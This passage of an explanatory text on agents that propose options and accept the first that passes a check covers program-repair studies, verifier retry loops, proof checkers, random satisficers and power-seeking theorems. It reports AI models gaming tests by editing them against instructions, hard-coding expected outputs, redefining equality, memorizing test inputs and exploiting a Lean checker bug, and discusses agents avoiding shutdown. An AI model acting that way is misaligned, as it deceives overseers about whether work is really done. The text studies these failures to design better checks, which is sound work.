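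Qi and colleagues repaired the test scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches for two defects, all incorrect, and after they added tests for those as well, it produced none. They suggested that GenProg's search space may not have contained correct patches for most of the defects. They also observed that a weak test suite can be good enough for human developers, who understand the program and want to fix it, but not for an automatic generator. Whether an acceptance test is adequate can therefore depend on the source of the proposals.

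A later system, Prophet, shows what a better order can do. Long and Rinard, in *Automatic Patch Generation by Learning Correct Code*, trained a model on 777 successful patches by human developers and used it to rank candidates by how likely they were to be correct. They tested it on 69 of the same defects, leaving out 36 cases that turned out to be deliberate changes of functionality. The search space contained a correct patch for 19 of the 69. Long and Rinard could then compare different orders over the same space:

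| Order in which the system tries patches | Defects where the first patch to pass is correct (of 19) |
|---|---|
| Random | 7 |
| By how suspicious the modified statement looks | 8 |
| Hand-written rules (a system called SPR) | 11 |
| Learned from human patches (Prophet) | 15 |

The random figure comes from a single seed, so it could have been slightly higher or lower. For five defects the order made no difference, because every patch that passed was correct. But for one PHP defect, about 50 patches passed, and the correct one came first in Prophet's order and twelfth in an order based on suspicious statements. In another case, the correct patch and one that returned early and left a result unset both passed a suite of 6,957 tests. Prophet's model ranked the bad patch lower because human developers rarely insert a return just before an assignment.

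Enlarging the search space made the first passing patch less likely to be correct. In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, Long and Rinard (2016) let both systems modify more statements and write more complicated code. The largest space contained correct patches for 24 defects, up from 19, but Prophet's first passing patch was correct for only 6, down from 15. Outside PHP, which has a much larger test suite, passing patches typically outnumbered correct ones by hundreds to one.

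Part of the decline was due to the 12-hour time limit, since a bigger space takes longer to search. But the limit doesn't explain the result for the PHP defects, where allowing more complicated conditions caused no time-outs and Prophet's count of correct first patches still fell from 10 to 7. In those three cases, an incorrect patch passed first and blocked the correct one, so the more capable generator had added false acceptances faster than good options.

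Since then, language models have come to propose many of the patches, and *A Survey of LLM-based Automated Program Repair* (2025) covers these systems. The acceptance test is still weak. *Automatic Programming* (2024) describes any test suite as an incomplete specification of what a program should do, so a patch may work only on the tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examined patches that had passed on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues. It found that the benchmark's validation ran only the test files that the developers' own fix had modified, which made the systems look significantly better than they were. The study also introduced a tool that generates tests on which two patches behave differently, so that a reviewer can compare a passing patch with the developers' fix.

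### Checks for an auditor

An auditor can start by shuffling the options and running the agent again, keeping the options themselves, the test and the threshold fixed. If the agent takes the first acceptable option, each acceptable option is equally likely to be chosen. With five acceptable plans, 14 shuffles give a 95% chance of seeing any particular one at least once. With 50, she needs about 150 shuffles, and it is usually easier to find the whole acceptable set by testing every option once. If the result never changes, either only one option is acceptable or the agent is ranking options by an undeclared criterion.

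*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) ran a check of this kind on 28 language models that chose between hotels. Each model saw every choice twice, with the order swapped the second time. Five models, most of them small or weak, took the first-listed hotel in 88% to 100% of cases, whatever the price or quality. Kireyev treated a model as locked to a position if it took the first-listed hotel more than 85% or less than 15% of the time. The highest rate among the other models was 80.7%, so a model can pass this check and still be strongly influenced by the order.

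Logging rejected proposals shows how hard the agent had to search. The share of proposals that pass is an estimate of α, which is needed to compute the bound P(H)/α. This share also indicates how accurate the test must be. If the agent rejects 999 proposals for every one it accepts, and the test wrongly passes one bad proposal in 2,000, about half of the accepted options are bad. Scores that climb steadily through the log suggest that the generator is learning from its rejections. An almost empty log could mean that the threshold is easy to meet or that the generator did its searching before submitting anything, so the log should also include the candidates that the generator discarded.

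The auditor can also replace the generator and keep the same test. Kali was in effect such a replacement. It could only remove functionality, yet it passed as often as the systems it imitated, so passing is weak evidence of repair. For the ticket agent, the auditor could substitute a generator that can only change the status of tickets, and its work would get a perfect score on Test 1. For a more demanding audit, she could use a generator that searches for the most harmful option that still passes, like the hostile AI in Armstrong's thought experiment, but in a sandbox. If it finds a harmful option that passes, the agent's good record so far depends on its usual generator, and the company should repeat the audit whenever it changes or retrains that generator.

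## Retry loops in language-model systems

A language model can propose candidates for almost any task that people can put into words, so it is easy to use as the generator with the first-found rule. Developers pair it with an automatic check, called a verifier, such as unit tests for a program, a proof checker for a proof, or a second model that judges the candidate. The verifier is the loop's acceptance test, and the system returns the first candidate that passes. After a failure, the system prompts the model again, either with the original prompt alone or with the failed candidate and the error message added. It stops after a set number of attempts.

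*MathlibLemma* (2026) describes a retry loop for proving small lemmas in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. A model drafts a proof plan and writes out the lemma with its proof, and a server compiles the result. If compilation fails, the system adds the failed code and the compiler's messages to the model's history and asks for a repair.

### How far to trust an accepted answer

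Suppose first that the system retries blindly, so that attempts are independent. Let g be the share of candidates that are correct, and assume that correct candidates always pass. Wrong candidates pass at rate f. One attempt then produces a correct accepted answer with probability g and a wrong accepted answer with probability (1 − g)f. A blind loop returns passing candidates in the proportions in which the generator produces them, so the share of accepted answers that are correct is

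g / (g + (1 − g)f).

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula. The table applies the formula with f = 0.05, which means the verifier catches 95% of wrong answers.

| Share of candidates that are correct (g) | Chance that one attempt passes | Chance that one of 50 attempts passes | Accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 52.5% | almost 100% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 14.5% | almost 100% | 69% |
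| 0.01 | 6% | 95% | 17% |

In the last row, a single attempt gives a correct answer 1% of the time, a wrong one 5% of the time and no answer 94% of the time. With 50 attempts, the figures are 16%, 79% and 5%, so the extra attempts mostly replace "no answer" with a wrong answer.

In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) proves a more general version in which correct candidates can fail. If they pass with probability τ, let a = τg and s = a + (1 − g)f. The chance of having a correct answer after at most N attempts is then (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N). The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are correct. The second is the chance that any candidate passes, which approaches 1 as N grows. More attempts therefore bring the chance of a correct answer closer to a/s, but never above it.

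This ceiling is hard to see in a short trial. Iyengar shows that false acceptances over N attempts reduce the chance of success by at most N times f, compared with a verifier that makes none. With f = 0.05, the bound is 15 percentage points for three attempts, but it reaches 100 points at 20 attempts and no longer limits the loss. A loop that did well in a trial with three attempts can therefore do much worse, relative to a verifier that makes no false acceptances, when someone raises the limit to 50.

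At g = 0.01, 95% of accepted answers would be correct only if the verifier passed no more than about one in 1,900 wrong answers, instead of one in 20.

False rejections also reduce the share of accepted answers that are correct. If the verifier rejects half of the correct candidates at g = 0.01, that share falls from 17% to 9%, because the loop keeps drawing after discarding a correct answer. Such rejections are common enough to matter. OpenAI warns that tests taken from real code changes can be too strict for judging models, because developers wrote them to validate one specific change rather than accept every valid solution.

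### Repeated sampling and its limits

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested blind retrying by having an open model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, attempt each issue in SWE-bench Lite, a subset of the SWE-bench software benchmark, up to 250 times. With one attempt, the model solved 15.9% of the issues. With 250, at least one attempt passed the tests for 56% of them, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system of the time. Retrying could also save money. Five attempts per issue with this model solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39.

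An issue counted as solved if a patch passed its unit tests, so the 56% includes any wrong patches that passed. Brown and colleagues found that for 11.3% of the issues, the test suite gave inconsistent results when they ran it repeatedly on the same candidate. Retrying gives a wrong patch more chances to pass such a suite. If the patch passes 10% of the time and the model submits it 20 times, it has an 88% chance of passing at least once. Running the suite five more times on any patch that passes would catch nearly all such cases.

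Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how many of the answers that passed a verifier were correct. They used two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP, each with an extended version that has many more tests. The original tests served as the verifier, and the extended tests determined whether an answer was correct. They drew at least 200 samples per HumanEval problem and 50 per MBPP problem to estimate the accuracy each model would reach with unlimited attempts.

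Answers that passed the tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. Several of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many times they tried. One wrong solution to a list-filtering problem converted decimals to whole numbers, but passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

The formula predicts part of this result, since a weaker model has a lower g and so a lower ceiling even if f is the same for every model. On the extended versions of both problem sets and on CodeContests, a set of competition problems, Iyengar found that f was higher for stronger models, meaning their wrong candidates were more likely to pass. A stronger model's accepted answers can still be more reliable because it makes fewer mistakes.

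Stroebl and colleagues also found that the share of wrong answers among accepted ones rose with the number of attempts. This is consistent with the formula, which doesn't depend on that number, because tasks differ in difficulty. The model solves easy tasks in the first few attempts, and the remaining tasks are the ones where a wrong answer is most likely to pass before a correct one.

This effect can be strong, as in a mixture where half of the tasks have g = 0.5, half have g = 0.01, and all have f = 0.05.

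| Attempt | Tasks still open before it | Answers passing on it that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 87% |
| 2 | 71% | 81% |
| 3 | 56% | 71% |
| 4 | 47% | 59% |
| 5 | 42% | 45% |
| 10 | 29% | 18% |

A user who doesn't know how hard a task is has reason to trust a tenth attempt less than a first, because nine failures are strong evidence that the task is hard. For any one task, though, the first and tenth attempts are equally trustworthy.

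The number of worthwhile attempts depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a correct one does good, an accepted answer is worth having only if its chance of being correct exceeds c/(1 + c). For c = 1 the threshold is 50%, so in the mixture above the system should stop after four attempts. For c = 4 it is 80%, and the system should stop after two. For c = 8 it is 89%, which even the first attempt doesn't reach, so the system shouldn't try at all. The calculation assigns no penalty to computation, so these limits come entirely from the harm done by wrong answers.

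Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in real samples. With a cost ratio of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared, and with a high enough ratio it was zero. For some model families, the share of wrong answers rose much more slowly and the best limit was much higher. A limit that works for one model may therefore not suit another, and they could not find an intuitive reason for the difference.

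Hard tasks also make retrying less useful than an average success rate suggests. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct answers problems from the MATH benchmark correctly 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would produce at least one right answer for 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

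### Asking more judges and running more tests

One way to reduce f is to ask the judge several times, or ask several judges, and go by the majority. Whether this helps depends on how often a judge would accept each of the wrong answers that get through. A majority of many judgements rejects nearly all answers that a judge would accept less than half the time, but accepts nearly all those a judge would accept more often than that.

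Suppose that 7% of wrong answers are deceptive enough to convince a judge 70% of the time, while the other wrong answers never convince one. Correct answers convince a judge 90% of the time. A single judgement passes 4.9% of wrong answers, but a large panel passes all the deceptive ones, or 7%. The panel also passes nearly all correct answers, but that gain is too small to compensate. At g = 0.01, the share of accepted answers that are correct falls from 16% with one judgement to 13% with the panel.

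Iyengar proves that extra judgements lower the ceiling if and only if they multiply false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Language-model judges met this condition on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, but not on GPQA, a set of science questions. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight judges.

Extra tests can have the same weakness if they all come from one misunderstanding. *Verification Trap* (2026) studied programming problems with a false premise. A model wrote the tests, and a selector used them to choose among 64 candidate programs. Raising the number of tests from 5 to as many as 30 hardly changed how often the selector chose a wrong program when a correct one was available, because the additional tests repeated the premise that had made the first five unreliable. On one benchmark the rate changed by no more than half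 a percentage point, and on the other it fell by about three points at most.

### What counts as correct for a coding agent

The formula requires a definition of "correct", and the share of accepted answers that are correct depends heavily on how strict that definition is. Two studies of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of 500 issues, illustrate this.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* examined passing patches from three coding systems. When the researchers ran all the developers' tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. Using generated tests, they found that 29.6% of passing patches behaved differently from the developers' fix. They inspected 77 of these by hand and judged 28.6% certainly incorrect. From this they estimated that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong.

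An issue can often have more than one valid fix, so different behaviour isn't always an error. But some of the errors were serious. In one case, a geometry program wrongly reported imaginary coordinates. The passing patch switched off the check in the mode where this happened, so the program then accepted coordinates that really were imaginary.

METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI systems, applied the stricter standard of whether the people who maintain the software would merge the patch. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by AI systems without knowing who had written each one. They also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Even after adjusting for this, METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches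 were just untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the problem.

The systems couldn't revise their work after a review, which human contributors normally do, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The 50% figure is therefore a poor estimate for current agents. The comparison is still useful to anyone setting up a retry loop, because it shows that the same passing patches can look about 89% reliable under one standard and 50% under another.

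### When the model sees why it failed

The calculations so far assume that g and f stay the same from one attempt to the next. Giving the model the error message can change both. The message may point to a real bug, which raises g, but it also reveals what the verifier checks, which can raise f.

Suppose feedback doubles g from 0.1 to 0.2 and raises f from 0.05 to 0.25. Attempts now pass 40% of the time instead of 14.5%, but only 50% of the passing answers are correct, down from 69%. Anyone who watches only the pass rate will think the feedback has made the system more reliable.

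In the extreme case, retrying with feedback reveals the test's answers. If a suite has 20 test cases and each error message shows the first failed case and its expected output, a program that stores these outputs in a table and looks them up will pass by the 21st attempt. The program contains no solution to the task, and without the messages it would almost certainly have failed.

Most feedback is less revealing, and much of the improvement it brings is real. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) let four models repair their own programs on 50 competition problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from solving none to solving eight, and the other three models each solved between one and four more than before. On one easier problem, Llama 3.1 8B failed three rounds in a row and then produced a correct solution, but on another it made the same kind of error in all five attempts.

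In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) isolated the unwanted kind of improvement. They altered the tests of existing benchmarks to contradict the written task, for example by changing one expected output from 2 to 3. In another version, they kept the original test and added a second that required a different result. They told the models to follow the written task when the tests conflicted with it. No correct solution can pass such tests, so g is zero and every pass is a false acceptance.

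GPT-5 passed 76% of the 349 SWE-bench issues with one altered test and 54% of the version with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of the altered competition problems, which each involve a single file. Some models edited the tests although they were told not to. Others wrote code that detected the test and returned the expected answer, counted how often the test had called it, or redefined equality so that every comparison succeeded.

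Zhong and colleagues compared giving models one submission with giving them up to ten submissions and feedback. The average pass rate rose from 80% to 83% on ordinary SWE-bench tasks, and from 33% to 38% on the tasks with contradictory tests, where a pass is a false acceptance. Retrying with feedback can therefore increase the rates of both ordinary success and false acceptance. The models received the extra attempts and error messages together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

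Impossible tasks are unusual, and agents may behave better when an honest solution exists. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 30 solvable programming tasks, ranging from a parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features and run them as often as they liked. Held-out tests combined the same features, as real users would. For a database, one visible test might check joining tables and another grouping rows, while a held-out test would do both in one query.

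Nearly all the agents scored close to 100% on the visible tests, but their scores on the held-out tests varied widely. For Claude Code, the gap between the two scores was 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the outer loop organized the search. Longer searches didn't reliably close the gap, and the worst cases often got worse. One agent built a 2,900-line "compiler" that contained a table of memorized test inputs.

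Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test results reward hacking, which suggests that the agents exploited the tests. *Countdown-Code* (2026) argues that a program which passes visible tests and fails hidden ones may contain an ordinary mistake. The distinction matters for explaining an agent's behaviour and for deciding whether to distrust it elsewhere. It does not affect the loop's reliability, because accepting either kind of program is a false acceptance.

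Stronger models generally passed more of the impossible tasks, although newer Claude models passed fewer than an older one. In *SpecBench*, however, stronger models had smaller gaps. These results are compatible because a stronger model is more likely to find an honest solution if one exists, but its ability can only help it find a way around the test if none does.

### Proof checkers as verifiers

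Proof checkers nearly eliminate false acceptance. Lean has a small kernel that checks every step of a proof. If the kernel is sound, the false-acceptance rate f is zero for the statement as written, and every accepted proof is correct even if the model produces only one correct proof in a million. Retrying then raises the chance of success without making accepted proofs less reliable, and false rejections only waste time.

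A system has to confirm that the kernel checked the proof. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a bug in versions of Lean before 4.20.0 that let the search command "apply?" report success when no finished theorem had passed the usual kernel check. At least three published proofs by the DeepSeek-Prover-V2 models relied on this bug.

*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) examined a similar proof by one of these models. The proof looked like a normal induction, but its inductive step tried a series of fallback commands, the last of which was "apply?". The researchers checked which axioms the proof depended on and found that it did not compile without that fallback.

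Models also find tricks that do not depend on this bug. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) identified nine patterns of cheating in proofs that compiled. Its detector converts the original problem and the submitted proof into syntax trees and checks that they are consistent. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* recommends using an up-to-date version of Lean, checking the axioms each proof uses, and having a list of permitted commands. It also points to comparator, a tool the Lean community released for this kind of strict checking.

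Even a perfect checker can't catch errors in the statement being proved. If someone formalizes the ticket task as "every ticket ends up with the status closed", the checker can accept a proof that plan D, the sham, succeeds, because the kernel has no access to what the company meant.

A mistaken statement may also be much easier to prove than the intended one. Suppose 2% of a collection's statements are wrong in a way that makes them trivial to prove, and a prover can prove 5% of the others. Of the statements it proves, 29% are then wrong. If further attempts let it prove 50% of the others, the share that are wrong falls to 4%. Retrying helps here, unlike in the ordinary loop, because the prover had already proved all the trivial statements and the new proofs are of correct ones. A person still has to read the statements to find the errors, but a statement is usually much shorter than its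 proof.

### Choosing the settings

Many designers base the retry limit on when success levels off. *The Debugging Decay Index* (2025) reports that most models lose 60% to 80% of their debugging ability within two or three attempts. *Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation* (2025) found that the share of remaining problems solved fell exponentially with each attempt, and adopted a maximum of five debugging attempts.

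A decline of this kind can occur even if the model isn't getting worse. In the mixture of easy and hard tasks above, the share of open tasks that pass falls from 29% on the first attempt to 9% on the fifth, though the model's ability on each task never changes. A fresh start may help if a long history of failures is confusing the model, but if only hard tasks remain, it mostly adds another chance that a wrong answer will pass.

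Giving up early can save more compute than the number of skipped attempts suggests, because attempts on hopeless tasks tend to be longer. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) found that models wrote longer outputs for inputs with lower pass rates. The limit on attempts should still depend first on how much harm a wrong answer would do. A loop that drafts code for careful human review can safely make more attempts than one that deploys its result.

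Hidden tests are the most direct protection against learning from feedback. In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero, but the models solved fewer ordinary tasks. Making the tests readable but not editable restored performance on ordinary tasks and prevented tampering, though models could still write code tailored to the tests.

A compromise is to let the model work with one set of tests and keep a second set outside the loop. In the hard case with g = 0.01 and f = 0.05, a second set that independently catches 95% of the remaining wrong answers would raise the share of accepted answers that are correct from 17% to 80%. This set could test combinations of features that the visible tests check separately, as the held-out tests in *SpecBench* do. If a candidate fails the hidden tests, the system can stop or start afresh, but it shouldn't tell the model why, because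 that feedback would gradually turn them into visible tests.

Hidden tests cannot show whether an agent can solve a problem itself if it can find the solution elsewhere. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) documents agents that reasoned about how the benchmark graded them, and one that searched for an existing solution using the exact wording of the issue. A designer therefore has to restrict access to published solutions as well as hide the tests.

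An agent also needs an acceptable way to stop without passing the tests. Zhong and colleagues let models end a run by flagging a faulty task for human attention. On the contradictory tests, this option reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. On the contradictory competition problems, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1% when the instructions told it to stop and explain any flawed test rather than to pass all the tests. A system that reaches its retry limit should likewise report that nothing passed, rather than return the last candidate as if it were an answer.

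Finally, the system should report how many attempts it made, including any from earlier runs on the same task, and whether the model saw error messages. In the mixture above, an answer that passes on the first attempt is correct 87% of the time and one that passes on the tenth only 18% of the time, but without the attempt count both would appear as "all tests passed". An auditor can check whether the real system behaves similarly by re-measuring a separate sample of accepted answers for each attempt number. If, after the third attempt, the share of correct answers falls below what the task requires, the limit should be three.

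## Choosing at random: what counts as one option

If an agent takes the first acceptable option, its choice depends on the order in which proposals arrive. A designer can remove that dependence by having the agent find every acceptable option and pick one uniformly at random. With N acceptable options, each has a 1/N chance of being picked, so the chance of a bad result is the share of acceptable options that are bad.

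An agent that chooses uniformly at random among acceptable options doesn't look for the highest score, the least effort or the smallest impact, so errors in those measures can't make an option more likely to be chosen once it has passed the acceptance test. If one acceptable plan in a million would be a disaster, the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of choosing it, whereas a maximizer may choose it every time.

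In the ticket example, the bad plans aren't rare. Under Test 1, the agent draws an honest plan (A, B or C) with probability 3/5. Under Test 2, the probability is 3/4, and plan E, the unauthorized refunds, has the remaining 1/4. The agent still does better than a maximizer, which never chooses an honest plan under either measure. But these fractions come from counting lines in a table, so they depend on what someone chose to list as a separate plan.

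### One plan listed twenty times

Suppose the software that lists the plans also records the order in which refunds go out, and it produces 20 versions of E that differ only in that order. All 20 pass Test 2, so the acceptable set now has 23 members, and the chance of refunds rises from 1/4 to 20/23, or 87%. The threshold, the test and the consequences for customers have not changed.

Splitting can also lower the chance of refunds. If the software lists 20 versions of plan A and one of E, the chance falls to 1/23, or 4%. With m versions of E and n versions of the honest plans, the chance is m/(m + n), so whoever writes the list can bring it as close to 0 or 1 as they like.

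Removing duplicates can make things worse. Suppose the agent collects 500 proposals from the generator that imitates support staff, which proposes refunds 1% of the time, and draws at random from those that pass Test 2. The chance of drawing refunds is about 1.2%. If an engineer deletes repeated proposals before the draw, that chance rises to about 25%. The refund plan almost certainly appears at least once among the 500, and it now counts as much as plan A, which staff propose 40 times as often.

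Merging similar plans is difficult because someone has to decide which differences matter. The order of refunds probably doesn't matter. But if the engineer also merges A, B and C because all three give customers an honest answer, E becomes one of only two options. Outsiders who submit proposals can raise their odds of being chosen by sending in the same offer many times with small changes. An auditor can test for this weakness by adding trivial variants of one plan to the list and checking whether the agent chooses that plan more often.

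### Actions, plans, policies and outcomes

Even with no duplicates, a designer has to decide what counts as one option in the agent's random draw. Suppose the ticket agent first decides whether to refund or reply, and if it replies, it then chooses between A, B and C. All four plans pass Test 2.

| What the agent draws uniformly | Equally likely cases | Chance of refunds |
|---|---|---|
| An action at each step | Refund or reply; then A, B or C | 1/2 |
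| A plan | A, B, C, E | 1/4 |
| A policy | Six policies, three of which refund | 1/2 |
| An outcome, recorded as the number of customers who confirm | 90, 92, 93, 95 | 1/4 |
| An outcome, recorded as the balances of customers' accounts | Unchanged or refunded | 1/2 |

A policy specifies what the agent would do in every situation, including those it never reaches. Under three of the six policies, the agent issues a refund. These three differ only in which plan the agent would have followed if it had replied instead.

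Recording outcomes in more detail favours plans that can vary in more ways. If the agent may round each of 20 refunds up or down to a whole dollar, refunding can produce 2^20, or about a million, different sets of balances. The honest plans all leave the balances unchanged, so they share a single set. An agent that draws uniformly from the possible sets of balances will therefore issue refunds almost every time.

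With continuous quantities there is nothing to count at all. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the classical case in 1889. Draw a chord of a circle at random. How likely is it to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle? Three ways of drawing the chord give three answers:

- Choose both endpoints uniformly on the circumference. With one endpoint at a corner of the triangle, the chord is longer than a side if the other endpoint lies on the opposite third of the circumference, so the probability is 1/3.
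- Choose the chord's distance from the centre uniformly between zero and the radius. The chord is longer if the distance is less than half the radius, so the probability is 1/2.
- Choose the chord's midpoint uniformly inside the circle. The chord is longer if the midpoint lies within a circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

Each method is uniform in the quantity it draws. A physical procedure, such as dropping straws onto a drawn circle, would settle the matter because it produces chords with definite frequencies, but the phrase "at random" doesn't specify one.

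An agent can run into the same problem with a single setting. Suppose any pace between 1 and 10 minutes per ticket is acceptable, but answers written in under 2 minutes tend to be careless. If the agent draws the number of minutes uniformly, it works that fast 11% of the time. If it draws the number of tickets per hour uniformly, between 6 and 60, it works that fast 56% of the time.

### Why larger sets of outcomes win

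In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved a general result about agents that choose according to the utility of outcomes, including uniformly random satisficers. In their definition, C is the set of options open to the agent, and each option is a probability distribution over outcomes. An option is acceptable if its expected utility is at least t, and the agent draws uniformly from the acceptable options. The chance that it chooses from a group X is the number of acceptable options in X divided by the number in C. If no option is acceptable, they set this chance to zero.

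Their example is a game of Pac-Man that can end in three ways. The player can run into a nearby ghost and die, or stay alive and reach either an apple or a cherry. One ending has utility 10, one 5 and one 0, and there are six ways to assign these numbers. With a threshold of 3, the endings worth 10 and 5 are acceptable, and the satisficer chooses between them with equal probability.

| Utility of apple | Utility of cherry | Utility of ghost | Chance of fruit | Chance of ghost |
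|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 50% | 50% |

Two assignments favour fruit, none favours the ghost, and four are ties. According to the paper's caption, two-thirds of assignments strictly favour fruit, which is true for the other three kinds of agent shown but not for the satisficer. The satisficer's average probability over the six rows is still two-thirds for fruit and one-third for the ghost, because each of the three endings is equally likely on average.

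Turner and Tadepalli describe this tendency as an inequality that holds "for most" permutations of the utility function. Each permutation reassigns the function's values among the outcomes. One group of options, B, beats another, A, by a factor of n if, for every utility function, at least n times as many permutations make B more likely than A as make A more likely than B. Ties count for neither side. In the table, the count is 2 against 0, so fruit wins by any factor.

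Changing the threshold doesn't remove the tendency. With a threshold of 7, only the ending worth 10 passes, so four of the six assignments favour fruit and two favour the ghost. With a threshold of 0, every ending passes, and fruit has a two-thirds chance of being chosen under all six assignments.

The proof swaps utilities between outcomes. If only the ghost passes under some assignment of utilities, swapping its utility with the apple's gives an assignment under which only the apple passes. Swapping with the cherry instead gives one under which only the cherry passes. Each assignment that favours the ghost therefore yields two that favour fruit. If there are 500 endings that involve staying alive for each way of dying, assignments that favour staying alive outnumber those that favour dying by at least 500 to 1. The same argument covers any agent whose choice depends only on expected utilities,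 even one that minimizes utility.

The larger group must contain copies of the smaller one, meaning that swapping outcomes turns the smaller group's options into options in the larger group. Having more options isn't enough. Suppose that staying alive offers only two gambles: a 70% chance of the apple and 30% of the cherry, or the reverse. Let the three outcomes have utilities 10, 9 and 0, in some order, and let the threshold be 8. If the ghost is worth 10 or 9, it meets the threshold and neither gamble does. If it is worth 0, both gambles meet the threshold and the ghost doesn't. The ghost is therefore the only acceptable option under four of the six possible assignments of utilities, even though staying alive offers two options.

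Turner and Tadepalli also considered Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game in which the player starts in a room full of traps. They imagined an agent that picks at random one of the screens it could be looking at after 1,000 steps, then plays to reach it. Far more of these screens require leaving the first room than staying there, so the agent will probably leave. This differs from pressing random buttons, just as driving to a randomly chosen destination differs from turning the steering wheel at random. Choosing randomly among outcomes can be more dangerous in a skilled agent, because it can reach whichever outcome it picks.

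### What the counting leaves out

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argues that theorems of this kind give little support to the fear that AI systems will disempower humanity. He concentrates on a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, in which an agent moves resources between regions of the universe, and a 2021 theorem by Turner, Tadepalli and three colleagues about agents that maximize reward. He treats the 2022 paper as a follow-up to that theorem.

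One of his objections is that counting permutations ignores the designer, who doesn't choose a utility function at random. An agent might be able to help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most permutations of the true moral values would favour one of the last three, but this is no reason to expect an agent with even moderate moral understanding to harm her.

This objection has less force against a uniformly random satisficer, because the counting also happens under the one utility function the designer actually wrote. The agent ranks everything above the threshold equally. In Armstrong's button example, the threshold accepts any future that contains the paperclip. If the agent can rearrange the universe and counts each arrangement as a separate option, nearly all the acceptable options involve rearranging it, and no permutation is needed.

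Thorstad's broader complaint still applies. Theorems showing a tendency to keep options open, for example by avoiding shutdown, don't establish that an agent would seek enough power to disempower people permanently. Turner and Tadepalli themselves wrote that their results don't prove that anyone will build such agents.

Thorstad also used a form of option splitting against the 2021 theorem. Models of this kind often represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can't leave, and most permutations of the reward favour going somewhere else. He replaced that state with "Dreamland", a large, inescapable network of harmless states where the agent might, for instance, count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that agents will tend to enter it.

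A defender of the theorem could answer that a sophisticated agent would notice how alike the states of Dreamland are. Thorstad sympathised with this answer, but then the number of states no longer predicts behaviour, so the original argument about shutdown also fails. If the defender instead accepts that agents would go to Dreamland, designers have an easy way to keep those agents harmless.

A uniformly random satisficer can't give the first answer, because it gives every listed option the same chance, however alike the options are. Its designer could therefore use the Dreamland trick and list plan A 1,000 times, which would bring the chance of refunds down to 1 in 1,003. But padding the list amounts to setting the probabilities by hand, and it would be simpler to write them down directly.

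### Weighting options instead of counting them

A base distribution gives each option a probability, which designers usually estimate from how often people would choose that option. If staff issue refunds nobody asked for 1% of the time, then 20 versions of that plan that differ in the order of refunds share the 1%, so splitting the plan into versions doesn't change the agent's overall chance of choosing it.

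Jessica Taylor built a selection rule on this idea in 2016. Her quantilizer ranks options by estimated utility, keeps the top fraction q as measured by base probability, and draws from that fraction. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the exact definition for a finite list. If P(x) is the base probability of option x, the cut-off is the option at which the probabilities, added from the top of the ranking down, reach q. Each option above the cut-off is chosen with probability P(x)/q, and the option at the cut-off gets the remaining probability. At q = 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer over the options with nonzero base probability.

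In the ticket example, the generator that imitates staff gives plans A to F probabilities of 40%, 20%, 20%, 1%, 1% and 18%. By number of customers who confirm a solution, the plans rank E, B, A, C, F, D.

| q | E (refunds) | B | A | C, F and D together | Average confirmations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 20% | 40% | 39% | 83.0 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 40% | 58% | 0% | 92.5 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 93.2 |
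| 0.01 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 95.0 |

Most of the benefit comes from lowering q from 1 to 0.5, which gains more than nine confirmations and doubles the chance of refunds to 2%. Lowering q further to 0.1 gains less than one additional confirmation and multiplies that chance by five.

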